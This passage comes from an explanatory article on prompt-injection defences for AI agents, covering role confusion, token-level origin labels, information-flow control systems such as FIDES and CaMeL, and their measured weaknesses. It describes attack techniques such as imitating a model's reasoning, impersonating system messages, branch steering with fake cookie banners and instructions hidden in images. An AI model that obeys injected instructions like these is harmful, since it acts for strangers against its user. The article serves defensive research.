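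The researchers then tested whether this confusion predicts which attacks succeed. They put the same harmful request into web pages with 212 different framings, some of which simply claimed that the user had written it. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2% of the time when the request registered least strongly as the user's, and 70% when it registered most strongly.

In another test, the planted text imitated the model's own reasoning. This raised the attack's success rate to between 56% and 70% on six OpenAI models. Without the imitation, the same request had almost always failed on five of them. In a chat version of the experiment, rewriting the fake reasoning in a different style while keeping its argument reduced the success rate from 61% to 10%.

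The position of text also matters. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model to follow the system message and treat the user's message as data. The model checked a password correctly every time while resisting one type of attack. But its success rate fell below 50% when they put a general remark, such as a statement that the model is an AI assistant, before the password instruction. The model had apparently learned to follow whatever came first, rather than everything marked as a system message.

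Another experiment gave a model rules about when to refuse, then added a sentence telling it to ignore them. The model should disregard that sentence if it comes from the user, but may follow it if it comes from the system message, which set the rules. An ordinary GPT-3.5 refused 100% of the time when the sentence came from the user and 74% when it came from the system message. After training on an instruction hierarchy, the figures were 99.8% and 99.2%. The training seems to have taught the model to disregard the sentence regardless of its source.

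A model that has learned to reject certain phrases might also refuse to follow the maintainer's fix, even though Alice specifically asked for it, because attackers often use similar words.

Neither study compared text by different authors on one web page, and the probes covered only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. But if models recognize a user's text partly by its style, a review that reads like a shopper's request could gain some of Alice's authority even when it is correctly marked as tool output.

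### Adding a signal to every token

A delimiter marks only the edges of a passage. A developer can reinforce the distinction between sources throughout the text by altering the numbers that represent each token inside the model. Someone who posts a review on the page chooses its words but can't control how the software makes this alteration.

*Instructional Segment Embedding* (2024) adds one of four learned vectors to each token, depending on whether it belongs to the system message, the user's message, data or the model's output. Several later designs build on this idea:

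- *ASIDE* (2025) gives the same word a different representation in an instruction than in data.
- *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations* (2025) adds the signal to the model's intermediate layers.
- *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) adds a second set of learned vectors for each role, to capture how instructions relate to their context.

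Wang and colleagues instead changed the numbers that mark each token's position in the sequence. If the system message ends at position *k*, the user's message normally starts at *k* + 1. They started it at *k* + 1 + *d*, with a gap *d* of 256 or 512, and retrained the model. This raised the share of attempts to extract a secret that Llama resisted from 33% to 62%, while retraining the delimiters reached only 35%. For attempts to take over the task, the share rose only from 33% to 37%.

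These methods differ in whether they could mark a single review:

| Method | Can it mark one review inside a page? |
|---|---|
| Delimiters | Yes, if the software knows where the review ends and the reviewer can't forge the marker |
| Datamarking or encoding | Yes, if the software knows where the review ends |
| StruQ | No, because it has one block for all data |
| Instruction hierarchy | Only if the software gives each review its own message or level |
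| Signal on every token | Yes, if the software labels each token and the model has a category for reviews |

Each "yes" depends on a label that already exists. *ASIDE*, for example, assumes that the software has a role label for each token before the model processes it.

### *Origin Is All You Need*

The token-level design that Zhang, Huang and Gu (2026), in *Origin Is All You Need*, published in September 2026 also changes how much the model draws on untrusted text. It assigns every token to one of four "rings":

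| Ring | Whose text it holds |
|---|---|
| 0 | The operator of the application |
| 1 | The model itself, from earlier in the conversation |
| 2 | The user, plus any other content the application trusts |
| 3 | Untrusted outside sources |

The ring enters the network in two places. At the input, the model adds a learned origin vector to the token's usual vector:

input = token vector + *α* × origin vector

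The model learns the multiplier *α*, so it can strengthen the signal if later calculations would drown it out. The ring then affects attention, the process by which a model decides how much each token should draw on earlier ones. Normally this depends on a score calculated from the tokens' contents. Zhang and colleagues add a number that depends only on their rings:

score(*i*, *j*) = (*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ) / √*d* + *B*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

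Here *q*ᵢ and *k*ⱼ are vectors the model computes for tokens *i* and *j*, *d* is the number of entries in each vector, and *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ are the tokens' rings. *B* starts as a large negative number when a token in ring 1 or 2 draws on a token in ring 3, and as zero for every other pair. In every layer, the model can still take in some untrusted text, but much less than usual.

They trained the modified models in two stages. The first used 105,000 ordinary conversations, exam questions, maths problems and coding tasks to adapt the models to the new parts. The second used 60,200 examples, of which 24,079 contained a planted instruction that the models were trained to ignore. Models trained without the ordinary examples resisted attacks about as well but gave much worse answers.

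The tests covered four open models with 0.36 to 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues also gave each model the second-stage training without the origin components, to see how much those components added. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-3-8B:

| Test set | No defence | Training only | Training and origin signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP (same kind as the training data) | 32.5% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
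| PI-Attack (classification tasks) | 21.3% | 2.3% | 0.03% |
| DataSentinel (classification tasks) | 24.1% | 8.6% | 0% |
| Math-Tutor (maths problems) | 17.2% | 0.3% | 0% |

On familiar attacks, the origin signal added almost nothing to ordinary training. It helped more with unfamiliar ones, especially on Mistral-7B, where it reduced the attack success rate on PI-Attack from 17.8% to 0.03%. The DataSentinel result is less certain because all the scores for the four models are multiples of 1/58, which suggests that the test used only 58 attacks. Zero successes in 58 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of about 5%.

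Most of the protection came from the change to attention. When the researchers switched it off but left the origin vectors in place, attacks on Llama succeeded 68% to 90% of the time, far more often than on the original model. The modified model had probably never learned to process untrusted text without following the instructions in it, because it had very little access to that text during training.

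To test whether the protected models were less useful, another model compared their answers to 805 ordinary requests with the original models' answers. A score of 50% means equal quality. The protected models scored 48.8% for Llama, 60.9% for Qwen, 49.5% for SmolLM2 and 42.7% for Mistral. Llama scored 58.1% with training alone, so the origin components may have lowered its score by about nine points. Unlike Alice's errand, these requests don't require the model to use anything from ring 3.

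Her software would have to put the reviews in one of the four rings. In ring 3, the model would largely ignore them, so it couldn't find the best-reviewed tie. In ring 2, it could read them, but they would have the same label as Alice's own request. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that ring 3 suppresses useful text along with attacks. They suggest adding more rings, or suppressing sources of mixed trust only moderately and having a separate detector check them.

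They also assume that the application supplies correct labels and that attackers can't change them. An application can identify a page as coming from a browser tool, and the paper's simplest policy is to put all such content in ring 3. In the paper, labels for individual passages are an optional refinement, but a page that mixes trusted and third-party text needs them.

The second-stage training examples are labeled more precisely than any real text would be. The researchers wrote the attacks themselves, so when they inserted one into a ring 2 document, they could assign only the attack to ring 3. A shop's software might record which customer wrote a review, but not which sentence is malicious, and software that could identify the malicious sentence could delete it instead of labeling it.

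### Learned preferences and enforced boundaries

The main objection to these methods is that none of them makes it impossible for the model to follow a third party's instructions. Chen and colleagues give databases as an example of a real boundary between commands and data. If a program supplies a command and its data separately, the database never treats the data as part of the command. Training a language model on labelled text only makes it less likely to follow instructions that appear in the data, and an attacker can keep looking for wording that works.

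Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did this with 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its developer's rules). Their programs proposed attacks, scored the results and used the best ones to generate more. They also ran a competition with over 500 people. The table covers three defences that mark outside text or train models to ignore instructions in it:

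| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| StruQ | 2% or less for hand-written attacks | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% |

Many of the successful attacks on StruQ impersonated a system message, as the research on role confusion would predict. Against prompting defences, attackers often presented their task as something the agent had to do before it could finish the user's. The attacks on StruQ only had to make the model print a chosen phrase, whereas the other two tests involved agents that could take actions.

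These attackers had more computing power and feedback than most reviewers have. Someone who posts a review on Alice's shop can't see how her agent responds to it. But if he can use the same agent, he can test drafts on his own copy and post the one that works.

Nasr and colleagues didn't test *Origin Is All You Need*, which came out after their study. Zhang and colleagues ran two adaptive attacks of their own with full access to Llama's internals. One succeeded 1.4% of the time, down from 50.7%, and the other about 1% to 2%, down from 48%. They argue, correctly, that no change of wording can move a token out of ring 3, but an attacker may still be able to exploit the small influence that ring 3 text retains.

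Their attacks were also easier to resist in one respect, because each used a single string optimised to work across many examples, while the attack that still beat StruQ 58% of the time used a new string for each one. The tests didn't include human attackers or the search methods that defeated the other defences, so the low rates don't yet show that the design would withstand them.

### How limits on actions change the value of a partial defence

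A defence that determined attackers can beat may still stop most attacks. Most instructions researchers find on real pages are crude, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can be useful against unsophisticated attackers as part of a broader defence. The same argument applies to markers and training. It is strongest when other software limits what the agent can do, because a model that obeys an instruction in a review then causes less harm.

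Suppose Alice's software never lets the agent put her card number in a public reply. Then even an attack that fools the model 96% of the time can't publish the number that way. But software outside the model has to enforce this limit. If the model itself checks whether a reply is safe, the review that got it to include the number may also get it to approve the reply.

*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) describes a common rule of this kind, in which software labels all tool output untrusted and prevents it from triggering sensitive actions such as sending email. That rule would stop Alice's agent from buying any tie based on its reviews. Her software could instead set the shop, the delivery address and the most she will spend, and leave only the choice of tie open.

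Within those limits, the agent still has to choose a tie, and rules about permitted actions can't determine which one is best. If a review contains an instruction to pick the polyester tie, only the model's ability to treat the review as a customer's opinion prevents the wrong purchase. Reducing the attack's success rate from 50% to 5% would prevent many bad purchases, even if a persistent attacker could eventually succeed.

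## Tracking provenance through the agent's steps

If reviews may influence only which tie the agent buys, the software enforcing that limit needs a record, at the time of purchase, of what influenced each part of the purchase. Labeling the reviews on the page helps, but the labels don't automatically carry over as the agent reads several reviews, writes notes, compares products and then calls a tool.

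Information-flow control passes labels from one step to the next. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) applies this method to agents and traces such labels to work by Denning in 1976.

### How labels combine

An integrity label marks how far a piece of data may influence actions. In the simplest scheme, data is either trusted or untrusted. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use this scheme in a system called FIDES. Each tool attaches labels to the data it returns, and anything the agent produces from several inputs gets the lowest label among them:

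label(result) = min(label(input 1), …, label(input *n*))

Before the agent calls a tool, ordinary software checks the labels on the call and its arguments against a policy, and blocks the call if they don't satisfy it.

Security engineers call a low label that spreads in this way *taint*. The rule is deliberately cautious. If a model reads a hundred trusted documents and one untrusted review, everything it writes next is labeled untrusted, because the software can't determine which ones the model used.

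A label can also list everyone who might have written the data. The label on combined data includes every name from the original labels. If the shop wrote the price and a customer wrote the review, a comparison based on both has the label {shop, customer}.

Secrecy labels list who may read a piece of text, and when the agent combines texts, only readers on every list may read the result. If Alice and the shop may read her card number, and anyone may read a review, only Alice and the shop may read a reply that contains both. A policy that checks readers would stop the agent from posting her card number in public. Costa and colleagues point out that such a policy limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it, since a review can still change what the agent tries to do.

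### The bow-tie page with one label, and with several

Suppose Alice's browser tool gives each page a single label. Her request is trusted, but the product page contains reviews, so the whole page is untrusted. The model reads both before it decides which tie to buy. Its decision is therefore untrusted, and a policy that allows only trusted purchases blocks it. One review is enough to block the purchase, even if the review is honest and the agent would have chosen the same tie without it.

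The result is different if each region has its own label:

| Data | Who could have influenced it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's request and saved address | Alice | Trusted |
| "Add to cart" button and product numbers | The shop | Trusted |
| Description of the tie | The seller | Untrusted |
| Reviews | Customers | Untrusted |
| Choice of the best-reviewed tie | Alice, the shop and customers | Untrusted |

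The button is now trusted, but the choice of tie still isn't, because the agent can't make it without the reviews. A policy that requires every part of the purchase to be trusted would block this purchase too. More precise labels help only if the policy also treats the parts of the purchase differently. Costa and colleagues give the example of a tool for sending messages, where the recipient must come from a trusted source but the message may include text from a web search. A similar policy for Alice might be:

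| Part of the purchase | May reviews influence it? |
|---|---|
| The kind of action, such as buying or posting | No |
| Who receives the money | No |
| The delivery address | No |
| The most the agent may spend | No |
| Which tie it buys | Yes, from the shop's list |

With 40 ties on the list, the reviews can contribute at most log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits to the choice of tie. Free text has no such limit and could contain an address or a new instruction. FIDES can record this difference by adding a data type to each label, so a policy can allow an untrusted yes-or-no answer but block an untrusted sentence. But a single "yes" could still make the agent spend £500, so the policy must also depend on what the answer controls.

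If one model reads the reviews and then writes the entire purchase request, the address and the kind of action come from the same tainted output as the choice of tie. The system therefore has to keep the reviews away from whatever decides the address and the kind of action.

### How CaMeL and FIDES separate planning from reading

CaMeL and FIDES both use two models, an arrangement that Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans and calls tools, and the other reads untrusted text but can't call tools.

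CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, makes the whole plan before the agent reads anything. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, describe the design in detail. For Alice's errand, it would work roughly like this:

1. The planner sees her request but not the page. It writes a short program that fetches the ties and their reviews, finds the product number of the best-reviewed one and orders it to her saved address.
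2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program needs the best-reviewed tie, the interpreter gives the reviews to the reading model, which returns a product number.
4. The interpreter stores the number with a record of its sources, and the planner never sees it.
5. Before placing the order, the interpreter checks those sources against the policy.

A review can't add a step that posts Alice's card number, because the program was complete before any model read the review. It can still make the reading model return the wrong product number. Foerster and colleagues therefore distinguish *control flow* (which actions run and in what order) from *data flow* (the values used in those actions). Planning ahead protects control flow, but protecting data flow depends on the policy. The protection can leave many ordinary tasks unfinished, as in the test where a strict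 version of CaMeL stopped every data injection but completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks.

FIDES instead calls its planner after every step. When a tool returns data that is less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in memory and gives the planner only a name for it, such as "review 7". The planner can pass this name to another tool, and FIDES fills in the text when it calls that tool. If the planner needs information from the text, it can use an isolated model to get a summary or an answer in a fixed format. The planner can also read the text directly, but this makes the conversation less trusted and restricts what the agent can do afterwards.

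In Alice's case, the planner could have the isolated model choose a product number, then pass the stored answer to the purchase tool without reading it. The address and the decision to buy would stay trusted, while the product number would keep its untrusted label.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. Without policy checks, an ordinary agent let 152 attacks succeed and FIDES let 21 succeed. With the checks on, the researchers found no genuine successes for either. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three against FIDES, which they rejected after inspecting them. The checks also stopped many ordinary tasks:

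| Tasks completed without attacks | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four groups, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks. The ordinary agent completed 42% with the same checks and 84% without them. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed required it to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy was meant to prevent. A user who wants the agent to follow a particular guide would need a policy that lets the user authorise this.

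Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but someone running a real agent can't know which fields future attacks will use. In one task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it saw a suspicious transaction. The agent decided from the amount and date, which were labelled trusted, so the policy allowed the change. But the sender of a payment chooses the amount, so if the transactions included incoming payments, a stranger could influence the decision without violating the policy.

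Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, also address the case where the user asks the agent to follow instructions it finds. In their example, the user asks the agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, and the agent finds an attacker's fake guide. The agent runs the attacker's commands to carry out the user's request, so the attacker doesn't have to override that request.

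Like FIDES, Prompt Flow Integrity replaces untrusted text with an identifier, and a separate agent with restricted privileges reads the text. Guardrails check for untrusted data that is about to enter a privileged tool call or that the agent is about to treat as instructions. Kim and colleagues measured how well agents complete tasks while resisting attacks. On AgentDojo, a standard agent scored 27.84% and Prompt Flow Integrity scored 55.67%. On a set of operating-system tasks, they scored 2.63% and 67.79%. No attacks succeeded against Prompt Flow Integrity on either benchmark, but it still failed to complete many tasks securely.

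### Planning a click before seeing the page

These designs work best when every tool has a clear meaning. A planner can write "order this product to this address" in advance, but the effect of a click depends on the page, and the planner can't locate the "Add to cart" button on a page it hasn't seen.

Foerster and colleagues have a planner write a plan with many branches. The planner predicts what might appear on the screen and specifies what to do in each case. A separate model then looks at the screen, and another checks whether it matches a prediction, such as "a cookie notice is visible". The answer determines which branch the interpreter follows. If the plan calls for a click, the model that sees the screen supplies the coordinates.

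Plans for computer use are much longer than those for ordinary tools. CaMeL's plans averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches on AgentDojo, compared with 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches for computer use. About half the steps in a computer-use plan were alternatives that the agent didn't need on a given run.

Foerster and colleagues tested this approach on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real computer applications. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the protected system completed 57% of 109 tasks that the same model had completed without protection, counting a task as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the figure was 28%. Extra attempts are useful for changing a font, but if Alice's agent made several attempts at a purchase, it could place several orders.

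An attacker can also exploit the branches. Most plans for using the web include a step for closing cookie notices, so Foerster and colleagues made an advertisement that looked like one. The agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. They call this *branch steering*, because the attacker chooses between steps the planner has already written. Checking against the page's code stopped the attack when the code identified the banner as an advertisement, but not when the banner used a different format. Another attack got past their strongest check by altering an advertisement's pixels so that the model returned the wrong coordinates.

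The researchers left CaMeL's data policies out of these tests because a click's coordinates give a policy too little to evaluate. They suggest translating coordinates into meaningful actions, and origin labels for each region of the page could help. If the browser labelled the supposed cookie notice as the advertiser's, software could block the click even if the model mistook the notice for a real one. This would work only if the label were correct.

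### How provenance gets lost

An agent can lose track of a text's source even when a tool labelled the source correctly at the start. Suppose Alice's agent reads a review that praises a tailor, summarises it and saves the summary as a note. A month later, she asks for a tailor, and the agent finds the note. If the software saved the summary without the source label, the stranger's recommendation now looks like the agent's own knowledge.

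Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, study three ways this can happen:

| What happens to the text | Example | Why simple tracking fails |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rewrites it | A private medical note appears in a report in different words | No sentence matches the original |
| It changes a decision | A search result makes the agent send data to an outside address | None of the search result's text needs to appear in what the agent sends |
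| The agent stores it | A document saved on one day appears in a report three days later | The first session's labels have disappeared |

FIDES's cautious rule marks as untrusted everything the model writes after reading untrusted text, so a summary would stay tainted. But the rule can't identify which text influenced the model's decision. If Alice's agent reads 30 reviews and a forum thread before buying a tie, all of them taint the purchase equally, including those it ignored.

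Cai and colleagues designed NeuroTaint to find the text that actually had an influence. It records what the agent reads, stores and does, and keeps labels with stored text so that they return when the agent retrieves it. After the agent has acted, NeuroTaint looks for traces of each source in the action. It first checks for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for copied text, using the ratio

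overlap = length of longest common subsequence / length of shorter text

A longest common subsequence is the longest sequence of characters that appears in the same order in both texts, even if there are gaps between the characters. If NeuroTaint finds no match this way, it compares the meanings of the two texts, then repeats that comparison with smaller pieces of the source, in case only a short passage of a long page matches.

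If no trace appears, NeuroTaint checks whether the source may still have influenced the agent's decision. It replaces the source with neutral text, such as a statement that the search found nothing, and has a model predict whether the agent would still have taken the action. If the model predicts that the agent would not have, NeuroTaint reports an influence. The model also provides a confidence score, which is its own estimate.

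NeuroTaint's test could miss some influences because it removes sources one at a time. If two pages each contain enough to cause the same action, removing either one may change nothing, and the test could count neither as an influence. An attacker who can post the same text in several places might benefit from this.

Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios they had written, in half of which untrusted text influenced a sensitive action. Its recall was 0.935 and its precision 0.921, which means it found 187 of the 200 influences and raised 16 false alarms. Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES. The comparison favors NeuroTaint, because its own developers wrote the scenarios and because FIDES has a different purpose. FIDES checks whether untrusted text *could* have influenced an action, so that it can stop the action in time. The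 benchmark counts an alarm as an error if the text turned out to have no influence, but such an alarm may be reasonable caution before a bank transfer. NeuroTaint runs only after the agent has acted, so it can help explain a bad purchase but can't prevent it.

Finding an influence also doesn't show whether it was legitimate. If NeuroTaint removed the reviews from Alice's errand, the agent might well choose a different tie. Alice would expect that, because she asked for the best-reviewed one. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of this research, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between influence and support. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without giving any good reason for it. An agent therefore needs separate records to work out why it bought a tie and to tell Alice what evidence there is that the tie is good.

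Wang and colleagues also advise more caution about this area than about older research on citing sources. They list FIDES, NeuroTaint and Agent-Sentry (which tracks chains of untrusted sources) among the preprints that had not been peer reviewed.

### Counting steps through untrusted sources

Suppose Alice asks her agent to buy a tie recommended on a fashion forum. A post there links to a blog that gives a product number. The agent found the blog only because of the post, but a record of the number's immediate source would list the blog and leave out the forum.

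Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, count such steps with a measure they call untrusted hop depth. A value that comes from the user or a trusted tool has a depth of 0. For a value from an untrusted source, the depth is

depth(value) = 1 + greatest depth among the inputs used to retrieve it

If a value has several sources, the system uses the greatest depth among them. The forum's address comes from Alice's request, so the link in the post has a depth of 1 and the product number on the blog has a depth of 2. Sequeira and colleagues treat a depth of 2 or more as a sign that an attacker may have passed an instruction through several sources to disguise its origin. But an honest recommendation would have the same depth, so depth alone can't identify an attack.

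Agent-Sentry combines the count with 16 other features, such as whether a value appears in the user's request. A classifier trained on earlier runs of the agent uses these features to allow an action, block it or mark it as uncertain. For uncertain actions, the system checks sensitive values against those from legitimate runs. If an action is still uncertain, a language model judges whether it fits the request.

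In a test on 5,380 recorded runs, the system allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. It did worse on shopping, where it allowed 93.7% of legitimate runs and blocked 90.3% of attacks, partly because shopping agents often have to use product details from untrusted pages. These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the depth count contributed.

Sequeira and colleagues' headline results on AgentDojo and a related benchmark, AgentDyn, are 95.1% and 94.3%. These come from a version that used rules instead of the trained classifier and was fitted to the same runs it was tested on. When the researchers kept the test runs separate, that version allowed 87.1% of legitimate runs and the trained classifier allowed 69.1%. The classifier allowed only 36.4% of legitimate shopping runs, though there were just 11 of them. In the same comparison, CaMeL blocked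 99.3% of attacks but allowed only 31.0% of legitimate runs.

Agent-Sentry's provenance records can be wrong because it relies on the agent's model to identify where each value came from. The model might, for example, attribute a stranger's comment to the maintainer. Agent-Sentry reduces this risk by checking whether the value appears in the reported source and in earlier untrusted text. Even with a correct record, it can't reliably catch an attacker who puts his account number in a realistic fake invoice.

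### Keeping labels when agents pass work to each other

Some systems divide a task among several agents. One might read a shop's pages and send a summary to another, which makes the purchase. If the summary doesn't label the source of each claim, the second agent may treat a reviewer's claim as the first agent's own finding. A compromised first agent could also remove a label or replace it with one naming a more trusted source. According to Wang and colleagues, few of the systems they surveyed report keeping records that would reveal such tampering.

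*Agentic AI Defense* tests an attack that hides an instruction in the logo of an email signature. People see an ordinary logo, and a text scanner finds no suspicious words. The attack works only if the agent uses a tool that extracts hidden text from images. The instruction then becomes readable, and the agent may pass it on as part of its normal output.

The defence, called decode-time provenance binding, labels the text as untrusted as soon as a tool extracts it. The software that connects agents to their tools signs the label with a secret key, so no agent can alter it without invalidating the signature. A compromised agent could still present a genuine label from other, trusted text, so the software also keeps its own record of which untrusted text has reached each agent. Before a sensitive action, it checks this record and ignores the agent's account of its sources.

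In tests with 24 hidden instructions, every attack succeeded without a defence, and 62.5% got past each of two text filters. The new defence stopped them all. Ordinary taint tracking did equally well within a single trusted system but failed when a label had to pass through a compromised agent. The researchers ran these tests on their own setup with a small set of attacks.

The rule for starting a label covers tools that extract or decode text, including those that read words in pictures, so it would apply if Alice's agent used such a tool on a seller's photograph. A plain-text review doesn't need decoding, so the software would need a separate rule to label it as untrusted.

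### Who may raise a label

If trust labels could only go down, an agent that had read third-party text could never do anything important with it. *Agentic AI Defense* therefore allows an authorised party to endorse particular data, meaning to mark it as trusted, and records each endorsement. This raised the share of legitimate tasks the system completed from 67% to 100%, with no loss of protection in the tests.

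Like delegation, an endorsement can't give text more authority than the endorser has. The shop has the sales records, so it can confirm that a review comes from a customer who bought the tie, but it can't turn the review into an instruction from Alice. Alice can do that for her own purchase, but her approval doesn't make the review reliable for other customers.

Third-party text mustn't control the decision to trust it. Zdancewic and Myers proposed a similar condition for the release of secrets in 2001. Under this condition, which they called robust declassification, an attacker who can interfere with a system should learn no more than one who only observes it. FIDES can enforce a form of this by releasing confidential data only when the decision to release it comes from a trusted context. Costa and colleagues reason that such a release can be assumed to be intentional.

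The condition needs some interpretation for endorsement, because a person usually has to read a text before deciding whether to trust it. A maintainer reviewing a proposed fix should let its contents affect her judgement of whether it is correct. The fix would control her decision improperly if it could trigger its own approval or change the standard for approving it.

A fixed test meets this condition well. If software accepts a product number only when it is on the shop's list, a reviewer can influence which number the agent submits but can't get an unlisted one accepted. Asking a language model whether a review is trustworthy is a much weaker safeguard, because the review can include text designed to sway the model's answer. A person can be deceived too, but she may know things that aren't on the page, and if the account is hers, she has the right to decide.

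### Endorsing a quotation

When the owner of the router guide quotes Dana's tip, he makes a new copy, which can have his label because he chose to include it. Dana's original comment keeps her label. The software should attach his endorsement to the exact words he copied. If it attached the endorsement to a link to her comment, she could change the text after he approved it.

The agent also needs evidence that the owner made this choice. Dana could write "the site's owner recommends this" in her own comment, so the evidence has to come from something she can't edit, such as the site's record of changes to the guide.

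Suppose instead that the site's software copies the comment with the most votes into the guide each night. Someone with enough accounts could then vote his own comment into the guide without the owner having seen it. The copy should keep the commenter's label until the owner reviews it.

### What a click on "approve" endorses

Alice can endorse an action by approving it, but how informative her approval is depends on the question she was asked. As with the forged maintainer's comment, the software should write that question from its own records, here the product, seller, price and address in the order, and not from the model's description.

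Alice's approval should apply only to that order. If the price or the address changes before the agent submits it, the software should ask her again. It also shouldn't treat the reviews as trusted from then on. She approved a purchase that they influenced, but she didn't agree to let them influence the next one, or to let the agent post a reply.

An attacker may also be able to affect how often the question appears. If a review can make the agent request the same purchase repeatedly, Alice may eventually approve it just to continue. Software can limit this by blocking repeats of a request once Alice turns it down, unless she asks for the purchase herself.
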